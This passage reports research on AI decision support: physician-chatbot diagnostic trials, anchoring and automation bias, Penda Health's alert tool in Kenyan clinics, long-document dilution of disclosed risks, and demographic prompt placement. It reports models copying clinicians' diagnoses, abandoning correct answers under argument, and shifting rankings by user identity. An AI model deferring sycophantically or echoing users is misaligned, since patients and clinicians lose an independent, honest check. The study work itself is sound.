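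Data access may have differed too. A facilitator in the later trial showed everyone how to paste in the whole case, whereas physicians in the 2024 trial could choose how much of it to give the chatbot. If some of them asked only about single symptoms, the model had less information than when the researchers tested it alone. The later improvement would then come partly from the model's access to the case, and hardly at all from the order of work or the comparison table.

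The size of the improvement is also uncertain. In a rough calculation from the published intervals, the model-first gain was about 8 points larger than the gain in 2024 (95% interval about 0 to 16), and the model-second gain was about 5 points larger (95% interval −2 to 11). A stronger test would randomly assign physicians in one trial to either an ordinary chat window or the customised system, with the same model behind both.

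### The model also read the physician's answer

The order in this trial affected the model's input as well as what the physician knew. When the model went second, it received the physician's answers along with the case. Its instructions were to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but the facilitator noticed in the transcripts that it often seemed not to.

Everett and colleagues checked this in a sample of 58 cases, 29 from each group, all based on two of the six patients. They compared the model's output in both groups with physicians' initial answers in the model-second group. When the model had not received those answers, its output included all three of a physician's diagnoses in 3% of cases (1 of 29), which is roughly how often the two would agree independently. When it had received them, its output included all three in 48% of cases (14 of 29). Full overlap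 on next steps rose from 24% to 52%.

A language model generates text from everything in its input, including any part it is told to disregard. The physician gets less from a second opinion that repeats their own diagnoses. If three of the model's five diagnoses are repeats, only two can suggest something new. The physician may also mistake the repetition for independent confirmation. In the model-second group, 97% said the recommendations had increased their confidence in their diagnoses.

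In the notation used earlier, the trial compared D(m, first, case) with D(m, second, case and physician's answer), so both position and data access changed. The comparison did not include D(m, second, case alone), where the system prepares its answer from the case and shows it only after the physician has answered. Some clinicians created this arrangement by mistake when they pasted in the case without their answers, but there were too few to analyse.

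Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, isolated the effect of adding clinicians' answers to the model's input. They took 67 sets of answers from the trial and ran GPT-4o, a later version of GPT-4, on the same cases with and without those answers. Adding them raised the share of runs that included at least three of the clinician's diagnoses from 8.3% to 79.4%. No physician took part in these runs, so the increase came entirely from the added text.

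They also tested 21 versions of eight models on 61 published cases, giving each model a clinician's list of diagnoses with the correct one removed. Seeing the list made GPT-4o 29.8 percentage points less likely to include the correct diagnosis in its own answer. The average drop was 5.4 points, and Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model from Google, showed almost no drop. The effect of the order of work on the output therefore depends heavily on the model.

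A model that resists a physician's mistakes may also resist corrections. When Lopez and colleagues argued for a plausible wrong diagnosis, GPT-4o abandoned a correct one in 97% of runs, but it accepted every correction when it had been wrong. Versions of GPT-5 that reasoned before answering abandoned a correct diagnosis in 6% to 7% of runs, but they accepted a correction in only 26% to 28%. Lopez and colleagues recommend asking the more compliant models for their answer before telling them what the physician thinks.

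Small changes in wording can also help. Adding a statement that the clinician was not confident restored most or all of the accuracy that three models had lost to a faulty list, and it did not reduce the benefit of a good list.

### An experiment where the order could not change the output

An older imaging study gives a cleaner estimate of how order affects the person. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven of them saw the AI system's results with the image. The other eight recorded a provisional answer before seeing the results and could then revise it. The system analysed only the image, so its output was identical in both groups.

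The radiologists who immediately saw the results reported 71% of the findings that the system had flagged, compared with 65% in the other group. This fits anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to the information that comes first. The gap came almost entirely from findings that did not need urgent care (76% against 65%). For critical findings, the gap was only 2 percentage points, perhaps because the radiologists examined those more carefully whatever the system showed.

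Radiologists who had already given an answer rarely changed it. They revised 70 of 10,560 provisional findings, or about 5% of those on which they and the system disagreed. In 47 of the 70, they added a finding that the system had flagged and they had missed. The system flagged about 11% of all findings, or roughly 1,160 for this group, so these additions raised the share of flagged findings they reported by about 4 points, from 61% to 65%. If the group that saw the results immediately would also have reported 61% without help, seeing them raised its share by about 10 points, so the same output had about two and a half times as much influence when it came first.

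That ratio is a rough guide, because each group was small and the 6-point gap between them was only marginally significant. Findings near the flagging threshold provide stronger evidence. The system displayed a red triangle when its confidence reached 60%. Radiologists who saw the results immediately were 24 percentage points more likely to report a finding just above this threshold than one just below it, compared with 11 points for those who saw them later. Since the later group revised so little, some of its 11 points probably reflect real differences between findings above and below the threshold. The larger increase in the immediate group is harder to explain without anchoring.

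Radiologists who saw the system's results immediately were influenced more by them, but the extra influence brought little benefit. The system was more accurate than the radiologists (94% against about 90%), but this group also followed its mistakes more often. On findings where experts usually agree, their accuracy was 2 points higher than the other group's when the system was right and 4 points lower when it was wrong.

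Holding back a model's answer until the physician has committed to a view keeps the two opinions independent, but the experiment also suggests that the physician may then disregard the model's. Everett's clinicians revised their answers far more readily than the radiologists did, possibly because their trial required them to paste in their work and reconsider it, or because a written critique is more persuasive than a red triangle.

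### When the advice is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's advice despite evidence against it. Anchoring can contribute to it, but people may also defer to a system they consult late or only when they choose to.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in how to use and question AI. They could consult GPT-4o's recommendations on six cases. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. The errors lowered average scores by 14 points (interval 8.3 to 19.7). Since they affected only half of the cases, the loss in those cases was probably closer to 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted the chatbot, so neither the training nor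 the freedom to ignore it protected them adequately.

Experience only partly protects physicians from being misled by wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers. The first ten suggestions were always correct, which would have encouraged the readers to trust the rest.

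The information shown beside the advice also matters. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial with 72 physicians and a newer model, half the physicians saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone. But the ratings came from three other models, so these physicians had extra information about each case as well as a reason to be careful.

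### The order in live care

All of these experiments used prepared cases or images, and the participants knew that no patient would be affected. No trial in live care seems to have randomly varied whether the model or the physician goes first. The closest is *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a 2026 trial that compared specialist visits in which a chatbot had assessed the patient beforehand with visits that did not involve the chatbot.

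The researchers found no signs that physicians were copying the chatbot's assessments. A classifier could not reliably distinguish the notes of physicians who had used the chatbot from those of physicians who had not, and the two groups did not differ significantly in their diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is good evidence against the wholesale copying that the experiments on prepared cases might have suggested, but weaker evidence against influence on individual decisions, since opposite changes could have cancelled out.

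## Clinics in Kenya: advice on request and advice that interrupts

Experiments on whether the model or the physician should go first have mostly used prepared cases, but Penda Health in Kenya has used a language model in both positions while treating patients. Penda runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, which together receive more than 1,000 visits a day. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a year of supervised practice, and often has no senior colleague to consult. In February 2024 Penda added a language model to its electronic medical records in a tool called AI Consult. Clinicians had to ask the first version for advice. The second version, introduced in January 2025, checks each visit automatically and interrupts the clinician when it finds a serious problem.

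### Advice at the press of a button

With version 1, a clinician pressed a button in the patient's record and chose one of four kinds of response, such as a short summary or a full review of the case. The model then received everything she had entered for that visit, except identifying details. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) found that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months of 2024. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reported about 60%, possibly for a later date.

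The clinicians whom Obong'o and colleagues interviewed mostly valued the advice, but some asked for it only in complex or ambiguous cases. If a case seemed familiar after the first few questions, they often managed without it. Any tool that gives advice only on request has this weakness, because a clinician who is confidently wrong has no reason to ask.

Clinicians often changed nothing even when they had asked for the model's advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), Kenyan physicians assessed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 in which the clinician had requested the model's full review. They judged that the advice led to no changes in 62% of these visits and to major changes in 13%. In 362 visits (25%), the clinician went ahead with a potentially harmful plan despite helpful advice from the model.

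Clinicians used the tool in about 47% of consultations in those months. If the reviewed visits were typical, the tool changed the record in roughly 0.47 × 0.38 = 18% of all consultations, and changed it substantially in about 6%. There was no control group, so the reviewers had to guess which changes the clinician would have made anyway.

In the review, 67 of 115 potentially harmful recommendations (58%) appeared at least partly in the final record, whereas the tool removed or reduced the danger in only 22% of the visits that began with a risky plan. This gap is weak evidence that clinicians preferred bad advice to good, because the two rates are hard to compare. When the researchers audited the most serious of the harmful recommendations, they found that many were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. A clinician could follow such advice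 by changing nothing, which would count as adherence even though the tool may not have influenced her at all.

### Advice that arrives while the clinician is writing

Version 2 sends the record to the model whenever the clinician finishes typing in the field for the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medications. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick and yellow as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a message that she must acknowledge before continuing. This makes a red alert hard to miss, but her decision stands unless she changes it.

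NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a visit in which Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought that a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. A yellow alert flagged his raised heart rate and suggested checking his heart. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. With version 1, she would have had to press a button to ask for help with what looked like a cold.

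Penda first tried running the model only when a patient was about to move to another room, such as the laboratory or pharmacy. This was too late, because the clinician had often already explained the next steps to the patient and felt uncomfortable taking them back. Unlike the radiologists who rarely revised their first answers, a clinician who changed her mind had to do so in front of a patient.

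Some clinicians also wrote up their visits afterwards, so a patient might already have collected the medicine when the model first received the prescription. The model can check only what someone has typed, so its data access during the visit depended on the clinician's habits. Penda had to coach clinicians to write their notes while the patient was still there. In three of the 12 patient safety reports that Korom and colleagues reviewed, the tool could not have helped because the clinician never entered the necessary details or the patient left too early.

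An automatic adviser can also interrupt so often that clinicians start to ignore its alerts, a problem called alert fatigue. In early tests, the model gave a red alert whenever parts of the patient's history were missing. These alerts were reasonable, but satisfying them all would have required clinicians to take notes differently, so Penda relaxed the threshold. It kept red for missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, because clinicians need them to choose tests and make a diagnosis. Another fault made the tool run again each time a clinician acknowledged a red alert, which could produce a cycle of pop-ups about notes she had not finished.

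Speed, like timing, mattered because advice had to reach clinicians before they moved on. When many clinicians began using version 2 at once, responses became too slow to be useful. Penda rewrote the software and brought the average response time below three seconds. It also chose GPT-4o, a fast model from OpenAI, over models that reason at length before answering, accepting somewhat less capability on difficult questions in exchange for speed.

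### Whether the model changed as well

Version 2 ran on GPT-4o, but published accounts differ on which model version 1 used. Obong'o and colleagues report GPT-4, while Agweyu and colleagues, in their safety review, report GPT-4o for July to September 2024. OpenAI released GPT-4o only in May 2024, so if the review is right, Penda must have started with an earlier model and switched by July. In that case, version 1 ran on the same model as version 2 in its later months.

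The instructions given to the model did change: version 2 added a summary of clinical guidelines, information about Penda's clinics and examples of what should count as green, yellow or red. These additions may have made the system more capable even if the model was the same. No study has compared the two versions on the same visits, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from better instructions and how much from a better position. However, version 1 reached about half of visits and version 2 was designed to reach all of them, and that increase in coverage did not require better answers from the model.

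### Shadow mode and visits "left in red"

Penda introduced the second version as an experiment, which allows a cleaner comparison. From January 30 to April 18, 2025, Penda gave version 2 to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the other half, it ran the tool in shadow mode, so the model checked their notes but they saw no alerts.

Penda's main measure was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the model's last response in at least one category was red. If a clinician changes the prescription after a red alert, the model checks the new one and will probably return yellow or green. The visit stays red if she acknowledges the alert and changes nothing. A high rate can mean that clinicians did not see the alerts, did not read them or disagreed with them. The rate in shadow mode, when clinicians see no alerts, serves as the baseline.

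At first, the alerts made little difference, and both groups left 35% to 40% of visits in red. Penda's staff reviewed the red alerts, found them generally sound, and concluded that the problem was how clinicians were responding. On March 1 they began what Korom et al. call active deployment. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained the tool and coached others, and Penda sent each clinician their left-in-red rate and their decile among their peers.

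| | January 30 to February 28 | March 1 to April 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Visits left in red, alerts shown | 35–40% at the start | fell to 20% |
| Visits left in red, alerts hidden | 35–40% at the start | about 40% |
| Reduction in diagnostic errors (95% interval) | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Reduction in treatment errors (95% interval) | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

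The underlying model stayed the same throughout, but the share of visits left in red halved among clinicians who saw the alerts and barely changed among those who did not. A change in the patients or the season would have affected both groups.

Much of this gap already existed before clinicians responded to an alert. In the group with alerts, the share of visits in which the model's first response was red in at least one category fell from 45% to 35% by the end of the study. In the other group, it stayed between 45% and 50%. The groups differed by 10 to 15 points at the first check and by about 20 points at the last, which suggests that half or more of the effect came from clinicians learning what would trigger a red response. Measuring only what clinicians did after each alert would have missed this part of the effect.

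### Management pressure as part of position

A tool's position includes the consequences of ignoring it. In February, a clinician could dismiss a red alert with one click. From March, ignoring an alert also worsened a score that her managers followed and that ranked her against her colleagues. She could still reject any piece of advice, but frequent rejections were more likely to be noticed. Immigration officers in the United States faced a somewhat similar situation when supervisors began overruling releases that the risk tool did not recommend.

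Coaching and peer comparison probably do not explain the whole change. In the first weeks, red alerts did not reliably appear on clinicians' screens, and during February Penda also fixed the slow responses and adjusted the instructions and thresholds. Some of the improvement must have come from making the alerts visible and quick. Those repairs also changed the system's position, but a manager who copies the ranking scheme without them should expect a smaller effect.

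The safety reports describe two deaths that Korom and colleagues judge potentially preventable. An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died early in the study, after the model had issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Penda could not establish whether the clinician had seen them. A young adult with chest pain died after seeing a clinician in the comparison group, where the tool ran in shadow mode and recorded red alerts that nobody could see. The model's capability was not the obstacle in either case, and the second death shows that shadow mode raises an ethical problem when the hidden output is good.

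People also learn to satisfy the measures their managers rank them by. A clinician can sometimes clear a red alert by writing a fuller justification, without treating the patient differently. Korom and colleagues checked the model's colours against the ratings of independent physicians. The physicians found diagnostic errors in 46% of visits left in red for diagnosis, 35% of those left in yellow and 21% of those left in green. For treatment, the figures were 68%, 54% and 34%. For the choice of tests, the colours were unrelated to the physicians' ratings. The left-in-red rate is therefore a reasonable guide to the quality of diagnosis and treatment, but pushing clinicians to clear red alerts about tests may achieve little.

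### Fewer errors in the first evaluation

Korom and colleagues report on 39,849 visits, although the two groups they compare add up to 39,579. They drew a sample of 5,666 visits, and 108 physicians rated the notes without knowing whether the clinician had seen alerts. In the period after coaching began, clinicians with alerts made 32% fewer history-taking errors, 10% fewer errors in choosing tests, 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

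The tool prevented a diagnostic error about once in every 18 visits and a treatment error about once in every 14. These rates are high because errors were very common. They imply that clinicians without alerts made a treatment error in about 57% of visits, by the physicians' standard.

UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick* warns that this unusually high starting rate and a non-standard way of measuring diagnostic errors may have inflated the reductions. A high starting rate means that a given percentage reduction prevents more errors, but it does not by itself explain the percentage. The measurement is a bigger concern because the physicians rated notes without seeing the patients. Clinicians with alerts wrote longer notes (about 600 characters against 490 at the end of the study), which can make the same care look better.

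Two physicians rating the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Random disagreement normally makes a real effect look smaller, so it doesn't suggest that the reduction is spurious. Ratings of the notes by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the physicians' ratings. One possible reason is that a language model gives higher ratings to notes that clinicians have revised to address another language model's feedback.

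The evidence that coaching reduced errors is also weaker than the left-in-red figures suggest. Korom and colleagues say the tool had a significantly greater effect after coaching began. A rough calculation from their published intervals supports this for history-taking, but for diagnosis and treatment the difference could be due to chance. For tests, the tool reduced errors slightly more before coaching.

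OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians who rated the notes, and several authors worked at OpenAI or Penda. Random assignment and blind rating limit how much these interests could have affected the result, but an independent trial was still desirable.

### A trial that followed the patients

A second experiment began four days after the first ended. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients at all 16 clinics. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical help to develop the tool but had no role in the trial. Two authors held stock options in Penda.

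The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14. A panel of Kenyan family physicians, who did not know which clinicians had used the tool, decided which events counted as treatment failure.

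Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. But after adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimated odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). The difference was not statistically significant, because the interval includes 1, the value for no effect.

The raw rate of treatment failure was higher with the tool, but the adjusted odds were lower. This may be because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the patients in the group with the tool but only 9% of the others. If treatment fails more often at clinics that supplied a larger share of the tool group, whether or not clinicians have the tool, the raw comparison will make the tool look worse than it is. The adjustment is sensible, but a result whose direction depends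 on it is weak evidence of benefit.

The records did improve. The panel rated 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes were each about 1.7 times as high with the tool as without it. All three results were clearly significant.

The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged the clinician's response unjustified in 71.6% of cases, so it must have faulted many clinicians who followed only part of the advice.

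These rates measure adherence, and the model's influence was probably lower. In the earlier experiment's comparison group, the share of visits that started in red was 5 to 10 points higher than the share left in red. So clinicians resolved some of the model's objections without seeing them, perhaps by completing their notes.

There is also weaker evidence that the tool changed specific treatments than that it changed the notes. Clinicians with the tool were no better at deciding which feverish patients needed antibiotics, and they diagnosed and treated high blood pressure about as often as clinicians without it. Some of these comparisons involved only a few hundred patients, so they could have missed moderate effects. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the 4 cents it cost to run the model. This is some evidence that the tool changed more than the notes,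 but the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance.

The tool may have had less influence in the trial than in March and April. The trial added no incentives to follow the advice, and Agweyu and colleagues do not report whether the earlier coaching and rankings continued. Many clinicians in the control group had probably used some version of AI Consult before the trial. If they remembered what it had flagged, they would have made fewer errors than clinicians who had never used it, and the trial would underestimate the tool's effect.

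### Better plans without a detectable effect on patients

The trial was large for a study of clinicians but small for a study of rare outcomes. Its designers planned it to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, with an 80% chance of finding a fall of that size. A standard formula gives the approximate number of patients for each group:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

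Here p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates without and with the tool. The trial's designers multiplied the number by 1.5 because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. On these assumptions, detecting a fall from 2% to 1% takes about 7,000 patients in total, before allowing for dropouts. Detecting a 23% reduction, the size the trial estimated, takes about 39,000, and detecting a 13% reduction takes about 128,000. Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the trial, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

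A reduction in errors also produces a smaller reduction in treatment failures, because not every error causes one. Suppose the tool prevents 72 treatment errors per 1,000 visits, as the first evaluation implies. The trial was designed to detect a fall in treatment failures of 10 per 1,000. For failures to fall that much, about one in seven of the prevented errors would have had to cause a failure within 14 days. If only one in 50 would have done so, failures would fall by about 1.4 per 1,000, and a trial would need more than 400,000 patients to detect the difference.

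The lower figure is plausible in primary care. Alastair Denniston, another co-author, points out in University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care patients have conditions that get better without much treatment. A clinician who prescribes an unnecessary antibiotic for a cold has made an error, but the patient will usually recover on time. The trial's estimate was 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range of 13 fewer to 1 more. This range makes a large benefit unlikely but is compatible with a modest one or none.

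Patients' reports can make worse care look better. In the first evaluation, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians saw alerts said they were not feeling better after eight days, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. About 60% of patients gave no answer. Korom and colleagues also found that patients were less likely to seek care elsewhere if they had received inappropriate medicines (7.9%) than if they had received only appropriate ones (12.3%). Patients who expect a prescription may be more satisfied when they get one they do not need. If the tool persuades clinicians to prescribe less, some of the resulting improvement in care could therefore look like a failure in these data.

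Other benefits take longer than two weeks to appear. Njeri's patient might need surgery, and an alert that led to his diagnosis could matter greatly for his health for years. But a 14-day follow-up would probably have counted him as a child who recovered from a cold, with or without the alert.

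## Experiments that change what the model can read

Penda's tool could not help when a clinician left important details out of the record. Researchers can measure the effect of such a gap with the test described earlier, which asks the same model the same question with and without one record. If R(m, a) is the recommendation model m gives with data access a, the effect of record r is R(m, a with r) − R(m, a without r).

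The method works for small details as well as whole files. *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) describes tests by researchers at UT Southwestern Medical Center using real emergency records. They paired patients who looked equally sick on arrival, though only one in each pair later got worse, and asked language models which to prioritise. Then they changed a single detail and asked again. Across 221,556 tests, one stigmatising detail moved some high-risk patients down the queue.

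A record affects a system's output only if the system has permission to read it, retrieves the right part, and uses that part. An office can check permission in the system's settings and retrieval by asking the system a factual question about the record. Checking use is harder because the office needs a second version of the case without the record.

### Adding one paragraph to an annual report

*Reading Is Not Using*, a study from August 2026, separately measures retrieval and use in language models that read a company's annual report and judge whether to buy, hold or sell its shares. For each of 12 US companies, the researchers wrote a paragraph disclosing a specific risk with checkable figures, such as a legal settlement or a loan condition the company was close to breaching. They discarded any paragraph that would have required changes elsewhere in the report.

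They then prepared versions of each document that differed only in this paragraph. One version contained the risk, and five had neutral text of equal length in its place. If J is the model's judgment, the marginal decision influence of the disclosure is

J(risk) − [J(neutral 1) + … + J(neutral 5)] / 5.

For most of the models, J was the probability of recommending "sell". If that probability is 40% with the risk and averages 36.8% across the neutral versions, the marginal decision influence is 3.2 percentage points. The researchers used five neutral versions because any change to the text shifts a model's output a little. They also inserted ten irrelevant paragraphs per company to find out how large these accidental shifts can be.

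Marginal decision influence is much narrower than a system's influence on an institution, because the formula doesn't include any human decision. A change in the model's probability may not change its recommendation either. If a fund sells whenever the probability exceeds 50%, a 3.2-point increase matters only for companies that would otherwise have scored between 46.8% and 50%.

The researchers next placed the same material in longer and longer documents, from 2,000 tokens (about 1,500 words) to 128,000, by adding accounting and legal text unrelated to the company. Nothing about the company changed, so a careful reader would have had no reason to give the risk less weight.

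### A fact the model can recite but barely uses

The main model was a 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, whose weights anyone can download. The table compares it with a larger model from the same family.

| Document length in tokens | Shift toward "sell", 9B model | Shift toward "sell", 27B model | Risks the 9B model could state when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 3.2 points | 10.5 points | 12 of 12 |
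| 8,000 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 12 of 12 |
| 32,000 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 12 of 12 |
| 128,000 | 0.4 | 3.4 | 12 of 12 |

In the two longest documents, the risk changed the 9B model's judgment no more than an irrelevant paragraph did. But when the researchers asked about the risk in a separate request, the model gave the correct facts for every company. It never reported the risk in the neutral versions, so it was not guessing.

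The severity of the risk still affected the model's answers in the longest documents, but less than in the shortest. The researchers wrote seven versions of each disclosure, from nearly harmless to near default. In the shortest documents, the probability of "sell" was 23 percentage points higher for the worst version than for the mildest. In the longest, the gap was 4 points, but the model still put pairs of risks in the right order 79% of the time, compared with 93% in the shortest.

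Small models from two other families, Llama and Gemma, showed the same decline. The evidence is weaker for more capable models. With full-length documents, the 27B model kept about a third of its initial response to the disclosure. When Qwen3.8-max, a commercial model, estimated the chance of default within a year, the disclosure's effect on its estimate fell from 6.1 to 3.2 points, but the decline was not statistically significant. The study tested no models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The low-cost Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite could state the risk for only 7 of 12 companies in long documents, so its problems began with finding the information.

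The researchers also removed disclosures from 20 real annual reports. With the 27B model, removing the disclosure from a 2,000-token excerpt changed the probability of "sell" by 3.7 points (95% interval −0.3 to 7.9). Removing it from the full report did not change it, although the model could state the disclosed facts in all 20 cases. This test is more realistic but harder to interpret, because a full report contains other facts, such as large cash reserves, that could justify giving the risk less weight.

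### Moving, summarising and restating the disclosure

The disclosure's influence seems to depend more on the amount of other text in the document than on its distance from the question. In 8,000-token documents, where the disclosure had some influence, moving it from 1,000 to 5,500 tokens from the question made no difference. Keeping it 1,000 tokens away but lengthening the document to 32,000 tokens reduced its influence by 0.8 points. In 128,000-token documents, it had practically no influence whether it was 1,000 or 64,000 tokens from the question.

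The position of the unrelated text changed how one model, a further-trained version of the 9B model, responded to the risk. When that text came first, in documents of 8,000 tokens or more, the risk made the model less likely to recommend selling. When it came last, in documents of 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, the risk made the model more likely to do so. The researchers have no explanation for this.

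Summarising removed the disclosure's influence even in the shortest documents. The 9B model took notes on each section and then made its judgment from the notes alone. In all 24 tests with short documents, the notes left out the risk because the model filled the limited space with figures such as revenue, expenses and cash. Better reasoning at the judgment stage could not have fixed this, since the risk was already missing. A longer limit, or an instruction to list every risk, might have given a better result.

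Asking the model about the specific risk first, then placing its answer immediately before the investment question, raised the disclosure's influence from 0.4 to 8.5 points at 128,000 tokens. The full document remained available. A restatement written by the researchers did about as well (8.8 points), but copying the original paragraph to the same place yielded an influence of only 1.3 points. The restatements were more compact and structured than the original, and it is unclear from the study which difference mattered. Giving Qwen3.8-max more time to reason did not help, and in short documents it cut the disclosure's influence from 6.1 points to about 2.

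An office can use this remedy only if someone knows which risk to ask about. It could also make a model overreact, for example by giving lawsuits too much weight when a compliance team always asks about them. In the shortest documents, the restatement raised the disclosure's influence from 3.2 to 12.6 points, and the study does not measure how strongly a sensible investor should respond.

### Blocking attention to the disclosure

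To see how the disclosure influences the judgment, the researchers intervened inside the 9B model. Language models use attention to draw on earlier parts of a text, giving more weight to some words than to others. The researchers set the weights on the disclosure to zero while the model was forming its judgment, so the disclosure stayed in the document but the model could not draw on it directly.

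Blocking only the heads that had paid most attention to the disclosure made no clear difference, probably because other heads could serve the same function. Blocking every head lowered the model's decision score by 0.092. Because any block might disturb the model, the researchers also blocked the neutral paragraph in the same place in the neutral document as a matched control. This raised the score by only 0.007. Relative to the control, blocking the disclosure therefore lowered the score by 0.099, about 45% of the 0.22 that the disclosure had originally added.

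As a further control, the researchers blocked an uninformative stretch of text elsewhere, but the results varied too widely between companies to be usable (95% interval −0.98 to 0.89). This is a reason for some caution about the method, although blocking the disclosure itself lowered the score for all 12 companies.

Besides attention, the disclosure can influence the model through a fixed-size running summary that some layers update as they process the text. When the researchers replaced this summary with one from the neutral document, about 65% of the disclosure's influence disappeared. The percentages for the two routes add up to more than 100 because the routes feed into each other.

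These interventions used 2,000-token documents, in which the disclosure still had an effect. They show how a fact reaches the model's judgment in a short document, but only indirectly why it fails to in a long one. At 128,000 tokens, the attention heads that had attended most to the disclosure gave it only a few percent of their earlier weight, which fits with the same routes weakening as text accumulates.

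### Successive records of emergency patients

Where the financial study added irrelevant text, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, compared readers as the information about a patient grew. They took the records of 79 randomly selected patients whom a Boston hospital had admitted through its emergency department. OpenAI's o1 model and two internal medicine physicians each suggested up to five diagnoses at three stages:

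- At triage, the records included the patient's age, sex, main complaint and vital signs, and a nurse's note.
- After the emergency physician's evaluation, they included the medical history, examination, laboratory results, imaging reports and the physician's reasoning.
- On admission to a ward or intensive care, they included the admitting team's own history, examination, assessment and plan.

Two other physicians, who did not know which answers came from the model, judged whether each list contained the final diagnosis or something very close to it.

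| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| Emergency physician's evaluation | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| Admission | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

These figures come from the preprint. *Science* published the study in April 2026 with 76 patients, and the triage results hardly changed. The model scored 67%, against 55% and 50% for the physicians, according to Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*.

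Both physicians were more accurate with the admission records than o1 was with the triage records. Using admission records instead of triage records raised o1's accuracy by 14 points and the physicians' by 20 to 22. Replacing a physician with o1 raised accuracy by 11 to 18 points at triage and by 4 to 11 at admission, where o1's lead over Physician 1 was three patients. In this comparison, the choice of records mattered at least as much as the choice of reader. The model's advantage was largest at triage, where it was least accurate.

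The experiment changes which records the readers are allowed to see. The rise in o1's accuracy shows that it used something in the later records, but doesn't show what. Those records contain the treating doctors' conclusions as well as new test results. Models tend to repeat a clinician's answer when they read it, so part of the gain could come from repeating the doctors' diagnoses. Removing the doctors' assessments while keeping the test results would separate the effects of the two.

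### The same fact in system or user instructions

The same sentence can affect a model's output differently depending on where it appears in the input. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) placed demographic information about the user either in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, which users seldom see) or in the user's own message. "Position" in their title refers to a place in the model's input, not the model's place in an office's workflow.

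Neumann and colleagues tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with 50 demographic descriptions, such as "Christian" or "union leader", and 40 scenarios. In each scenario, the model ranked four cases for a scarce resource. They compared rankings with Kendall's τ. When there are no ties, τ is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. In an organ transplant example, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked the cases A, C, B, D when the system prompt identified the user as Black, and A, B, C, D when the user's message did. Four cases make six pairs, and only B and C changed order, so τ = (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67.

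When the text stated the user's identity explicitly, putting it in the system prompt rather than the user's message moved five of the six models' rankings further from those they gave without demographic information. When the text only hinted at the user's identity through tastes and values, the larger models' rankings moved further if it was in the user's message. In another task, the models described demographic groups to different audiences. Claude 3.5 Sonnet described centrists as lacking courage when the system prompt identified the user as a nationalist, but described them neutrally when the user's message did so.

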